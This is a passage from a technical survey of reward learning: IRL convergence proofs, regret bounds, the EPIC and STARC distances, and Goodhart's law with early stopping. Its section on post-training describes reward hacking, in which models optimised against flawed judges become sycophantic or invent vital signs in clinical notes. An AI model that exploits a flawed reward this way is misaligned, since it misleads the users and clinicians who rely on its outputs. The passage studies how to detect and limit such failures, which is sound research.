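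For a concave $L$, the shortfall in log-likelihood is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the maximiser, so halving this bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. A weaker condition than concavity can also be enough. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality requires that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ c\,\big(L^*-L(\theta)\big)$$

for some $c>0$, where $L^*$ is the maximum. A zero gradient then implies a zero shortfall, and four times as many rounds halve the bound. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes an offline method whose convergence argument relies on geometry of this kind. The network with the flat stretch violates the inequality for every $c$.

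Without such a condition, theorists settle for proving convergence to a stationary point. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves averaged convergence of this kind for its own reward update, and calls this the strongest guarantee available unless the reward approximator is convex. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) instead aims for steady improvement, by keeping each new reward within a region around the old one where the likelihood is certain to rise. But this assumes the optimal policy for the old reward is available at each step, which brings back the inner loop. The likelihood can also level off below the maximum even if it rises at every step.

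### What the simulations measured

Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each method received one expert trajectory, and the scores are averages over six random seeds. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, GAIL is an adversarial imitation method, and f-IRL learns a reward from the states the expert visits.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | Zeng, state-only reward | Zeng, state-action reward | Expert |
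|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

On each task, the better of the two versions beats f-IRL, but by only 1% on Walker and 2% on Hopper, and neither version wins on every task. The single-loop form of f-IRL has no convergence proof, so having a proof can't explain which methods perform well here. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the tested program, which replaces the exact values in step 1 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method.

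High scores in the original environment are also weak evidence that the reward is right, so a second experiment tested the reward more directly. The learner with the convergence proof inferred a state-only reward from a simulated ant and used it to train a new policy for an ant with a disability. The policy scored 188, which is 59% of the 320 reached by training on the true reward. Rewards from other methods gave 156 for f-IRL, 130 for the adversarial method AIRL and −1 for IQ-Learn, which infers rewards indirectly from learned values. When the learner instead inferred the reward in the disabled ant's own environment, from the healthy ant's demonstrations, the score was 222. The experiment can't show how much of the gap between 188 and 320 came from incomplete optimisation and how much from having one demonstration or an ambiguous reward.

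### Estimated values and average guarantees

Zeng and colleagues' theorem requires exact values, as well as infinitely long runs to estimate the gradient. For finite state spaces and linear rewards with bounded weights, *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) removes both requirements. Its algorithm simulates runs that stop with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. A later reward is collected only if the run has not yet stopped, so the undiscounted sum of rewards over such a run has the same average as the discounted sum over an endless one. With $\gamma=0.9$, a run lasts ten steps on average.

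The algorithm returns the average of the rewards it tried over $T$ rounds. Renard and colleagues bound how far the expert falls short of optimal under that reward, which is the reward-compatibility measure with an entropy bonus added:

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{shortfall}\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{real}}+O(\gamma^H)+O(1/\sqrt T).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ allows for an expert who is not quite optimal under any reward in the class, and $H$ is the length of the demonstrations. Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ simulated steps. Bringing the resulting policy's action probabilities within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$, because the shortfall grows with the square of the difference between the policies. The second result also requires the expert to visit every state.

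The order of growth leaves out a large constant. Each round estimates the value of every action in every state, so a world with 100 states and 4 actions needs at least 4,000 simulated steps per round. The bound also lacks a necessary term for the number of demonstrations. Given a single demonstration over the tiles, the algorithm would push the rug penalty to its upper limit however long it ran. The proof averages out the error in the demonstrations as if the learned weights did not depend on those demonstrations.

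Convergence in expectation is also weaker than the PAC guarantees of earlier sections. If the expected shortfall is 0.01, up to one run in ten could still have a shortfall of 0.1 or more. By this argument, ensuring a shortfall of at most 0.1 in 95% of runs requires an expected shortfall of 0.005, which takes 400 times as many samples as an expected shortfall of 0.1. Renard and colleagues leave a high-probability bound to future work.

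### Very wide networks

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves global optimality when the reward is a sufficiently wide neural network. The network has one trained layer of $m$ units, each of which outputs zero for negative inputs, like the unit that got stuck in the rug example. With many randomly initialised units, some will respond to the rug. In a very wide network, each unit also needs to change only slightly to alter the output, so few units switch on or off during training. The reward is then almost linear in the weights, and the objective is concave up to an error of order $m^{-1/2}$.

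The algorithm updates a second network, which estimates the values, once per reward step. The average squared gradient falls as $K^{-1/8}$ over $K$ reward steps, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. A nested version needs only order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ reward updates, instead of $\varepsilon^{-8}$, to bring this average down to $\varepsilon$. It uses more value updates for each reward update, but by the paper's bounds the total number of value updates grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$ in both versions, so merging the loops does not reduce how fast that total grows in the worst case.

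The bound includes an error of order $m^{-1/4}$ from the network's finite width $m$, which more training steps don't remove. Ignoring constants, reducing this error to 0.01 requires a hundred million units. The experiments used two layers of 64 units, for which $m^{-1/4}$ is 0.35, and soft actor-critic instead of the analysed value updates. The learned policies still reached 83% to 99.5% of the expert's score on four MuJoCo tasks from one demonstration. Either ordinary networks perform much better than the bound guarantees, or good imitation doesn't require the best reward. Zhang and colleagues list the need for large width as a limitation.

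Their claim to recover the true reward is also narrower than it sounds. The final corollary assumes the learner already knows the true reward of one action in a state, and it bounds the shortfall in likelihood, not the error in the reward. The number of demonstrations given by its formula shrinks as $1/m^2$. With $m=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives less than one demonstration, so it can't be used to estimate how many a learner needs.

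### When the assumption does the work

Some proofs establish a unique solution by making an assumption that guarantees it. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) alternates between learning values for the current reward and fitting the reward to demonstrations from a fixed dataset. It assumes that the sensitivity of the values to the reward, multiplied by the sensitivity of the reward to the values, is below 1. Each round then brings any two starting points closer together, so the procedure converges to a single fixed point. But when $\gamma=0.9$, adding 0.1 to every reward adds 1 to every value. If the reward parameters are the rewards themselves, the first sensitivity is therefore at least 10, and the second must be below 0.1 for the assumption to hold.

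Liu, Summa and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They train a potential that strips redundant shaping from a given reward, and train a policy on the result. As in Zeng and colleagues' proof, one part must change faster than the other. Here, the potential has to stay close to its best value for the current policy while the policy changes slowly.

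For this to work, the best potential must be a single, stable target, so the proof assumes that the potential's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola in every direction. This assumption can hold for a table of potentials or a linear function, but the experiments use neural networks. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum. But swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing the output, so any minimum with two different hidden units has a matching minimum at different weights.

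Liu and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights to stabilise training. The penalty is the same for both twins, so it does not restore strong convexity. They describe their algorithm as an approximate implementation inspired by theory, and suggest the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality as a more realistic assumption. The version of their method with a KL penalty raised average returns by 12% to 108% across eight simulated tasks. These gains are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

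### Adversarial imitation controls the policy

Adversarial imitation also alternates between a reward and a policy, which makes it easy to mistake for reward learning. One player picks the reward under which the learner looks worst compared with the expert, and the other improves the policy. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big[J(\pi_E;r)-J(\pi;r)\big].$$

If the maximum is at most $\varepsilon$ and the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal R$, the learner's true return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this doesn't identify the true reward. Once the occupancy measures match, the learner and expert have equal returns whether the rug penalty is 3, 30 or zero, so comparing their returns can't determine the penalty. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the existing convergence proofs for GAIL.

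Even the learned policy may differ from the expert's. Renard and colleagues give an example with one state, two actions and a class of reward functions that each give both actions the same reward. An expert who picks each action with probability one half and a learner who always picks the first action have equal returns under every reward function in the class, although their action probabilities differ by one half.

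The theory of performance guarantees is well developed. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, fit a model of the environment and use the demonstrations to update the reward. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations grows as $\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's return. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts this term by a factor of 100. They also prove a lower bound that matches except for the factor $\log|\mathcal R|$. The algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from those it tried, and the guarantee does not cover the rewards used during training.

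### Exact convergence for reward machines

A stronger result is possible when the reward can take only finitely many forms. A reward machine is a finite automaton that moves between internal states as events occur and outputs a reward on each move. It can encode a task such as "bring coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle", where the reward for reaching the office depends on whether the robot has already picked up coffee.

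*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that receives the true rewards but doesn't know the reward machine that generates them. This is easier than inferring rewards from people's choices. The agent acts on a guessed machine and learns separate action values for each of the machine's internal states. When the guessed machine predicts the wrong rewards for an episode, the agent stores the episode as a counterexample and searches for the smallest machine consistent with all the counterexamples. Since there are only finitely many machines of each size, it can eliminate the wrong ones. The paper proves that the agent converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, but gives no rate of convergence.

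The first condition for convergence is that the agent labels every location correctly after finitely many episodes. In a ten-square office grid, for example, a robot can get from the square next to the coffee to the office through either a clear square or an obstacle. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle on the clear square too, both routes produce the same sequence of labels but only one earns the reward, so no reward machine can fit the data.

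The second condition is that each episode lasts at least $2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1)-1$ steps, where $|M|$ is the number of locations and $|A|$ the number of machine states. This gives the agent time to meet a sequence of events on which a wrong machine fails. For the ten-square grid and a four-state machine, the minimum is 10,239 steps. With 100 locations, it is about $10^{31}$.

In tests on simulated floor plans, Verginis and colleagues capped episodes at 1,000 steps, which meets the condition for a four-state machine only if the world has six locations or fewer. The agent still learned its tasks, even with randomly chosen sensor models, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But when the agent started from random labels and never updated them, the search for a consistent machine took so long on 12 of 75 floor plans that the team dropped them from that comparison.

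## How errors in the reward become losses in behaviour

Even after training converges, a learned reward contains some error. The resulting loss in return depends on both the size of the error and where it occurs, because optimisation shifts the policy towards behaviour whose learned reward is too high.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose the learned reward $\hat r(s,a)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $r(s,a)$ for every state and action. Any policy then accumulates an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at the first step, $\gamma\varepsilon$ at the second and so on, so its returns under the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat r$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

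$$J(\pi^*;r)-J(\hat\pi;r)=\big[J(\pi^*;r)-J(\pi^*;\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*;\hat r)-J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\hat\pi;\hat r)-J(\hat\pi;r)\big].$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The middle one is never positive, because no policy does better than $\hat\pi$ under $\hat r$. The regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same reasoning gave the loss of $2H\varepsilon$ in tasks with $H$ steps.

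A robot with one state and two actions shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the actions have true rewards of 0.02 and 0, but the learned reward is 0.01 for both. The learned reward then doesn't distinguish between them, so the robot may always take the worse one. If it does, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the factor of 2 for any approximate model of an environment, including one with wrong transition probabilities. Errors in these probabilities can change a policy's return far more than errors in the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the return by at most 1, but an error totalling 0.01 in each state's next-state probabilities can change it by 33. The course notes *Approximate Planning* add a term for imperfect optimisation. If the planner falls 0.5 short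 of the best return under the learned reward, the limit on the loss rises from 2 to 2.5.

### A rare error that optimisation finds

Training controls the average error on the training data, so the error can still be large in some places. This is why the greedy robot went behind the sofa based on a single comparison. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example that more data of the same kind may not help.

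Suppose a language model produces bad outputs with probability 0.001. Their true reward is $-1$, but the learned reward gives them $+1$. All other outputs have a reward of 0 under both. The mean squared error is then $0.001\times2^2=0.004$. A developer who checks 500 of the model's outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no bad ones.

The developer now trains the model to maximise the learned reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$. Here $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, with the same role as $\eta$ in the result on greedy sampling. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $e^{\beta\hat r(y)}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At $\beta=10$, the weight of the bad outputs before rescaling grows from 0.001 to $0.001\times e^{10}\approx22$, while the weight of all other outputs stays at 0.999, so 96% of the trained model's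 outputs are bad.

The average learned reward rises from 0.001 to 0.96 while the average true reward falls from $-0.001$ to $-0.96$. The learned reward's root-mean-square error here is 0.063. If it had been within 0.063 of the true reward everywhere, the loss could not have exceeded 0.13. The share of bad outputs is 13% at $\beta=5$ and reaches half at $\beta=6.9$. Lower pressure or early stopping would therefore limit the damage, but also limit the benefit of a correct reward.

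### Coverage links average error to regret

Average error can still give a guarantee if the labelled data cover the outputs that the trained model will produce. Write $\pi_f$ for the model that ideal training yields under a reward $f$, so that $\pi_f(y)\propto\pi_0(y)e^{\beta f(y)}$. Let $\rho$ be the distribution that the labelled outputs come from. Measuring regret by the true reward minus the KL penalty, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

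$$\text{regret}(\pi_{\hat r})\ \le\ \frac\beta2\,C\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(r-\hat r),\qquad C=\max_{0\le t\le1}\max_y\frac{\pi_{r_t}(y)}{\rho(y)},\quad r_t=(1-t)\hat r+t\,r.$$

The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a model to its probability among the labels. The maximum is over all outputs and all models between the one trained on the learned reward and the one trained on the true reward. The variance appears instead of the mean squared error because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the trained model.

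The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_r)/\beta$. Following the straight line from $\hat r$ to $r$, and differentiating the logarithm of the normalising constant twice, gives an exact formula:

$$\text{regret}(\pi_{\hat r})=\beta\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{r_t}}(r-\hat r)\,dt.$$

No output is more than $C$ times as likely under $\pi_{r_t}$ as under $\rho$, so each variance in the integral is at most $C$ times the variance under $\rho$. The remaining integral of $1-t$ equals $1/2$.

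In the example, suppose the labels come from the original model. Training makes bad outputs 957 times as common, so $C=957$. The variance is 0.004, and the bound is $5\times957\times0.004\approx19$. The true regret is about 1.6, of which 0.96 is lost reward and 0.64 is the KL penalty. The bound is loose because it applies the worst coverage along the whole line, but the share of bad outputs drops below half within the first sixth. The formula still shows why poor coverage is a problem. With a coverage factor of 957, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require a variance below 0.00002.

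A second theorem replaces the largest ratio with an average one. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's learned and true scores:

$$\big|J(\pi;\hat r)-J(\pi;r)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\rho)}\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_\rho\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the policy is from the data, and $1+\chi^2$ is the average of the squared ratio $\pi(y)/\rho(y)$ over the data. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, the first factor is 30.2 and the second is 0.063, which gives 1.91. The actual gap is also 1.91, because the trained model scores 0.96 under the learned reward and $-0.96$ under the true one.

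This bounds how misleading the learned score is for one policy, not the regret. The three-part argument from the start of this section turns it into a regret bound by adding the gap for the best policy, which is at most 0.063 here. The total of 1.98 is much closer to the true regret of 1.6 than 19 is. But when the error is small, the first theorem gives the tighter bound. If every error falls to a tenth of its size and the coverage stays the same, the first bound shrinks a hundredfold because it scales with the variance, while the second shrinks only tenfold because it scales with the variance's square root. This is consistent with the earlier finding that, with a KL penalty, the number of comparisons needed can grow as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

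Tang and colleagues also separate a shift in prompts from a shift in responses. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data but 10% of the prompts in use, the factor for prompts is 1.35, and it multiplies the factor for responses. Their full theorem adds terms for the noise of evaluating a policy on a limited number of prompts and for clipping extreme values in the KL estimate. Testing on more prompts reduces the noise but not the reward term. To reduce that term, a developer needs a more accurate reward or labelled data that better matches the policy. The developer typically can't compute the term, because pairwise comparisons don't reveal the mean squared error against the true reward.

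### Choosing which outputs to label

The coverage factor depends on the true reward, which is unknown when the labels are collected. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore take a class $\mathcal F$ of rewards that might be true and minimise the largest coverage factor over the class. For each output, they find the highest probability that it could have after training on any reward in the class:

$$\bar\pi(y)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\pi_f(y),\qquad \rho^*(y)=\frac{\bar\pi(y)}{Z},\quad Z=\sum_y\bar\pi(y).$$

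The distribution $\rho^*$ is called the envelope distribution. The worst-case coverage factor of any distribution $\rho$ is the largest value of $\bar\pi(y)/\rho(y)$, which is at least the average of this ratio under $\rho$, namely $Z$. For the envelope distribution, the ratio equals $Z$ for every output, so no other distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor.

The class they use contains every reward $\hat r+u$ whose correction $u$ has a standard deviation of at most $M$ under the trained model $\pi_{\hat r}$ and a range of at most $S$. With $p=\pi_{\hat r}(y)$, the envelope is then

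$$\bar\pi(y)=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(p)}},\qquad \sigma(p)=\min\Big\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\ S\Big\}.$$

This is the probability of $y$ if its reward alone rises by $\sigma(p)$, the largest increase that the class allows. The formula depends only on the output's probability under a model trained on the current learned reward. To sample from the envelope, a developer can generate outputs from that model and keep rarer ones with higher probability.

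If we treat the bad outputs in the example as one output and the good ones as another, and the class is just wide enough to contain the true reward, the envelope puts half the labels on bad outputs and has a worst-case coverage factor of 2. The factor is 1,000 for labels on the original model's outputs and 23 for labels on the trained model's outputs, only 4% of which are good.

The difference matters most when there are many distinct bad outputs and each label corrects the reward of only one. With 100 equally likely bad outputs, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to find them all with 95% probability. With 71,000 labels from the original model, at least 73% of the trained model's outputs will still be bad, with probability at least 95%. In practice, one label may correct the reward for many similar outputs, so the difference could be smaller.

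Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this with a language model that answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. The model originally agreed with the user 3.1% of the time, and optimisation at $\beta=4$ against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, whereas the same number of envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. The experiment isolates the effect of the labels because it allowed only two answers per question and computed the trained model exactly.

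In a second, more realistic experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge model scored the notes for completeness, which favoured notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. A separate language model rated the quality of the untrained model's notes at 0.651, compared with 0.563 after training with labels from the original model and 0.658 after training with envelope labels. Envelope labels prevented the harm, but the improvement over no training was tiny, and no physician rated the notes.

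The theory also depends on $M$ and $S$. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that a developer typically can't verify that the true reward lies in the class. If $S$ is too small, the envelope may give few labels to the worst errors.

Their theorem also assumes that training reaches the ideal model $\pi_{\hat r}$ exactly, so the regret bound does not cover a model whose training stalls before that point. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem on which a basic policy-gradient method takes exponentially long to get close to the best reward. The original model gives the best response at least one time in six, but training makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty.

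### Standardising rewards before comparing them

The sup-norm bound can also greatly overstate the loss in tasks with many steps. In the two-state world of the hall and the dock, shaping changed one reward by 10, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the bound allows a loss of 200. The actual loss is zero, because shaping preserves the ranking of policies.

The ordinary $L_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is no better. The distance between the original and shaped rewards is 13.5. But the distance between a reward of 0.01 for staying at the dock and a reward of $-0.01$ for staying there is only 0.02, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful distance must ignore scaling and shaping but detect when the ranking of policies is reversed.

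Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It replaces each reward $R$ with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are drawn independently from fixed distributions, such as uniform ones. If shaping raises the potential of state $s$, the reward for leaving $s$ falls, but the average reward for leaving $s$, which the formula subtracts, falls by the same amount, so the changes cancel. Changes in the potential of $s'$ also cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the standard versions of the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling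 and shaping and 1 for opposites.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, is a family of distances that also remove redistribution over next states. One member picks any fixed policy $\pi$, with value function $V^\pi$, and uses

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s).$$

This is the advantage of each action over following $\pi$. STARC then divides the result by its length, so that scaling no longer matters, and measures the distance between the two normalised lists of numbers. In the two-state world, with uniform distributions for EPIC and a uniformly random policy for STARC, both formulas happen to give the same standard version of the reward.

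| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 0 | $-0.225$ |
| Hall, move | 0 | 9 | 0.225 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Dock, move | 0 | $-10$ | $-0.725$ |

The methods differ when actions have uncertain results. In the earlier example of slipping wheels, where moves from the hall succeed 80% of the time, adding 1 for arriving and $-4$ for slipping changes no policy's return. STARC removes these additions, but EPIC counts them as a difference. If the robot slipped only 10% of the time, the same additions would add 0.5 per attempt on average and could change which policy is best. A distance must therefore use the transition probabilities to account for whether the additions matter. STARC doesn't need a formula for these probabilities, since a learner can estimate the expectation and $V^\pi$ from sampled transitions.

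### The regret bounds behind EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues prove that if $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the learned reward, its regret satisfies

$$J(\pi^*;R)-J(\hat\pi;R)\ \le\ \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

$K$ is another coverage factor. It is the largest ratio, over both optimal policies and all time steps and transitions, of the policy's probability of making the transition at that step to the transition's probability in the chosen distribution. In the two-state world with a uniform distribution, $K$ is 8 and the multiplier $16K/(1-\gamma)$ is 1,280. For a reward with $\|R\|_2=1$, the bound therefore guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if the distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is below 0.0008.

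The bound is loose, but it holds for any transition probabilities as long as $K$ stays finite. This is consistent with the finding that feedback from one environment may carry no information about rewards in another, because EPIC assumes access to both rewards on every transition, including those that never occur in the original environment.

Skalse and colleagues object that the bound measures regret against the size of the reward, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same. Rewards of 100 for arriving and $-400$ for slipping make $\|R\|_2$ large without affecting any return. They instead measure regret against the range of possible returns. For every STARC distance $d$ there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

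$$J(\pi_1;R)-J(\pi_2;R)\ \le\ U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi;R)-\min_\pi J(\pi;R)\big)\,d(R,\hat R).$$

They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, for at least one such pair of policies. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They prove that EPIC has neither bound in this form.

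Both bounds are possible because return is linear in the occupancy measure, which means each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures. If the angle between the directions of the learned and true rewards is small, the two rewards rank a pair of policies differently only when the policies have nearly equal returns under the true reward. STARC distances are equivalent to this angle, up to constant factors.

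The lower bound still allows a reward at a large distance to lead to a good policy. Take the altered reward from the discussion of feasible sets, which gives $-8.1$ for staying in the hall. It has the same optimal policy as the original, so perfect planning loses nothing, yet the STARC distance is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 2. The distance reflects how the altered reward can misrank other policies. Consider a robot that stays in the hall with probability 0.53 at each step and remains at the dock once it arrives. Its return is 8.1 under the original reward but slightly below zero under the altered one. The altered reward therefore ranks it below a robot that shuttles forever, which earns 0 under both. A planner choosing between these two policies would pick shuttling and lose a return of 8.1, out of a best possible 9.

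### Using the distances in practice

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the equivalent version of STARC. It was 0.782 for DARD, an earlier distance that also uses the transition probabilities but has no proven regret bound. These correlations can help rank rewards, but they don't provide the constant $U$ needed to turn a distance into a limit on the loss.

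The STARC proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions. Gleave and colleagues extend their bound to continuous spaces by also assuming that rewards change smoothly. The distances also become hard to compute in larger environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the exact EPIC formula requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

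Estimating the distance between two rewards from samples can introduce large errors. In a simulation of a robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy. The true distance is zero, but their estimate was 0.90, because noise in the samples always increases the measured distance. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the two estimates were still in the correct order.

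The distances also need a true reward for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that include one, where they avoid the need to train a policy. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest building a more expensive proxy once and comparing other rewards with it, though someone must still establish how close the proxy is to the true reward. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward.

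They also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in larger groups. This works if the methods make independent mistakes. But methods that all learned from the same people may agree closely on a wrong reward if those people share errors, as the demonstrators did about arithmetic tools.

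## Choosing a policy when the true reward stays uncertain

A developer has to choose a policy even when there is no true reward to check it against. To allow for errors in the learned reward, the developer can stop training early or pick the policy with the highest worst-case return across the reward functions that remain plausible.

### Why true return can rise and then fall

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, and the rest of its points to policies that randomise. A reward defines a direction in this space, and the best policy for that reward is at the corner farthest in that direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this geometry to explain why optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward,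 can backfire. Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a robot chooses once between three routes, so that its policies form a triangle.

| Route | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rug | 0.6 | 1 |
| Behind the sofa | 0 | 0 |

Training starts at the centre of the triangle, where the robot takes each route a third of the time and the true return is 0.53. The learned return rises fastest if the robot mainly cuts back on the sofa route, which raises the true return too. Training reaches the edge of the triangle when the robot takes the rug 53% of the time and the tiles 47%, for a true return of 0.79. From there, the learned return can rise only if the robot takes the rug more often and the tiles less, which lowers the true return to 0.6 at the corner, where it always takes the rug.

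Larger problems work the same way. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, steepest ascent on the proxy from inside the polytope at first raises both returns. Each time the path hits a new face, it turns further away from the proxy's direction, so the true return becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. The angle between the rewards is a STARC distance, and it is 28.6° in the example.

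Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments to measure how common such falls are, using grid worlds, grids with a cliff, random transition tables and decision trees. They made the proxies by mixing a random true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. True return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on their mix of environments and on the proxy errors being random. Learned rewards have systematic errors, so their rate could be higher or lower.

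### When to stop

Let $R_1$ be the proxy, and suppose the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of it. Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1};R_1)-J(\pi_i;R_1)}{\|d^{\pi_{i+1}}-d^{\pi_i}\|}<\sin\theta\,\|R_1\|,$$

where $\|R_1\|$ is the length of the proxy after removing the parts that don't affect the ranking. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance travelled. When it falls below the threshold, the path makes an angle of more than $90°-\theta$ with the proxy, so some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy decreases along it.

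Along the edge of the triangle, the gain per unit of distance is only 9% of the gain on the first stretch. Training therefore stops at the edge for any $\theta$ above 5.2°, which includes every correct bound, since those are at least 28.6°. But a developer who wrongly believes the angle is at most 3° will continue training to the corner and get no protection.

If gains per unit of distance shrink throughout training, as they do under steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return. In the experiments, where the exact angle was available, the rule prevented every fall. However, it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and generally less when the angle was small. In the triangle, the robot that stops at the edge earns 0.21 less than it would on the tiles, while Karwowski and colleagues' upper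 bound on this loss is 0.75.

A developer can also search the whole polytope instead of one training path. The policy with the best worst-case return over all rewards within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$ maximises the proxy return minus a penalty. The penalty is $\tan\theta\,\|R_1\|$ times the length of the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy. Every local maximum of this objective is also a global maximum.

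### The worst reward in the feasible set

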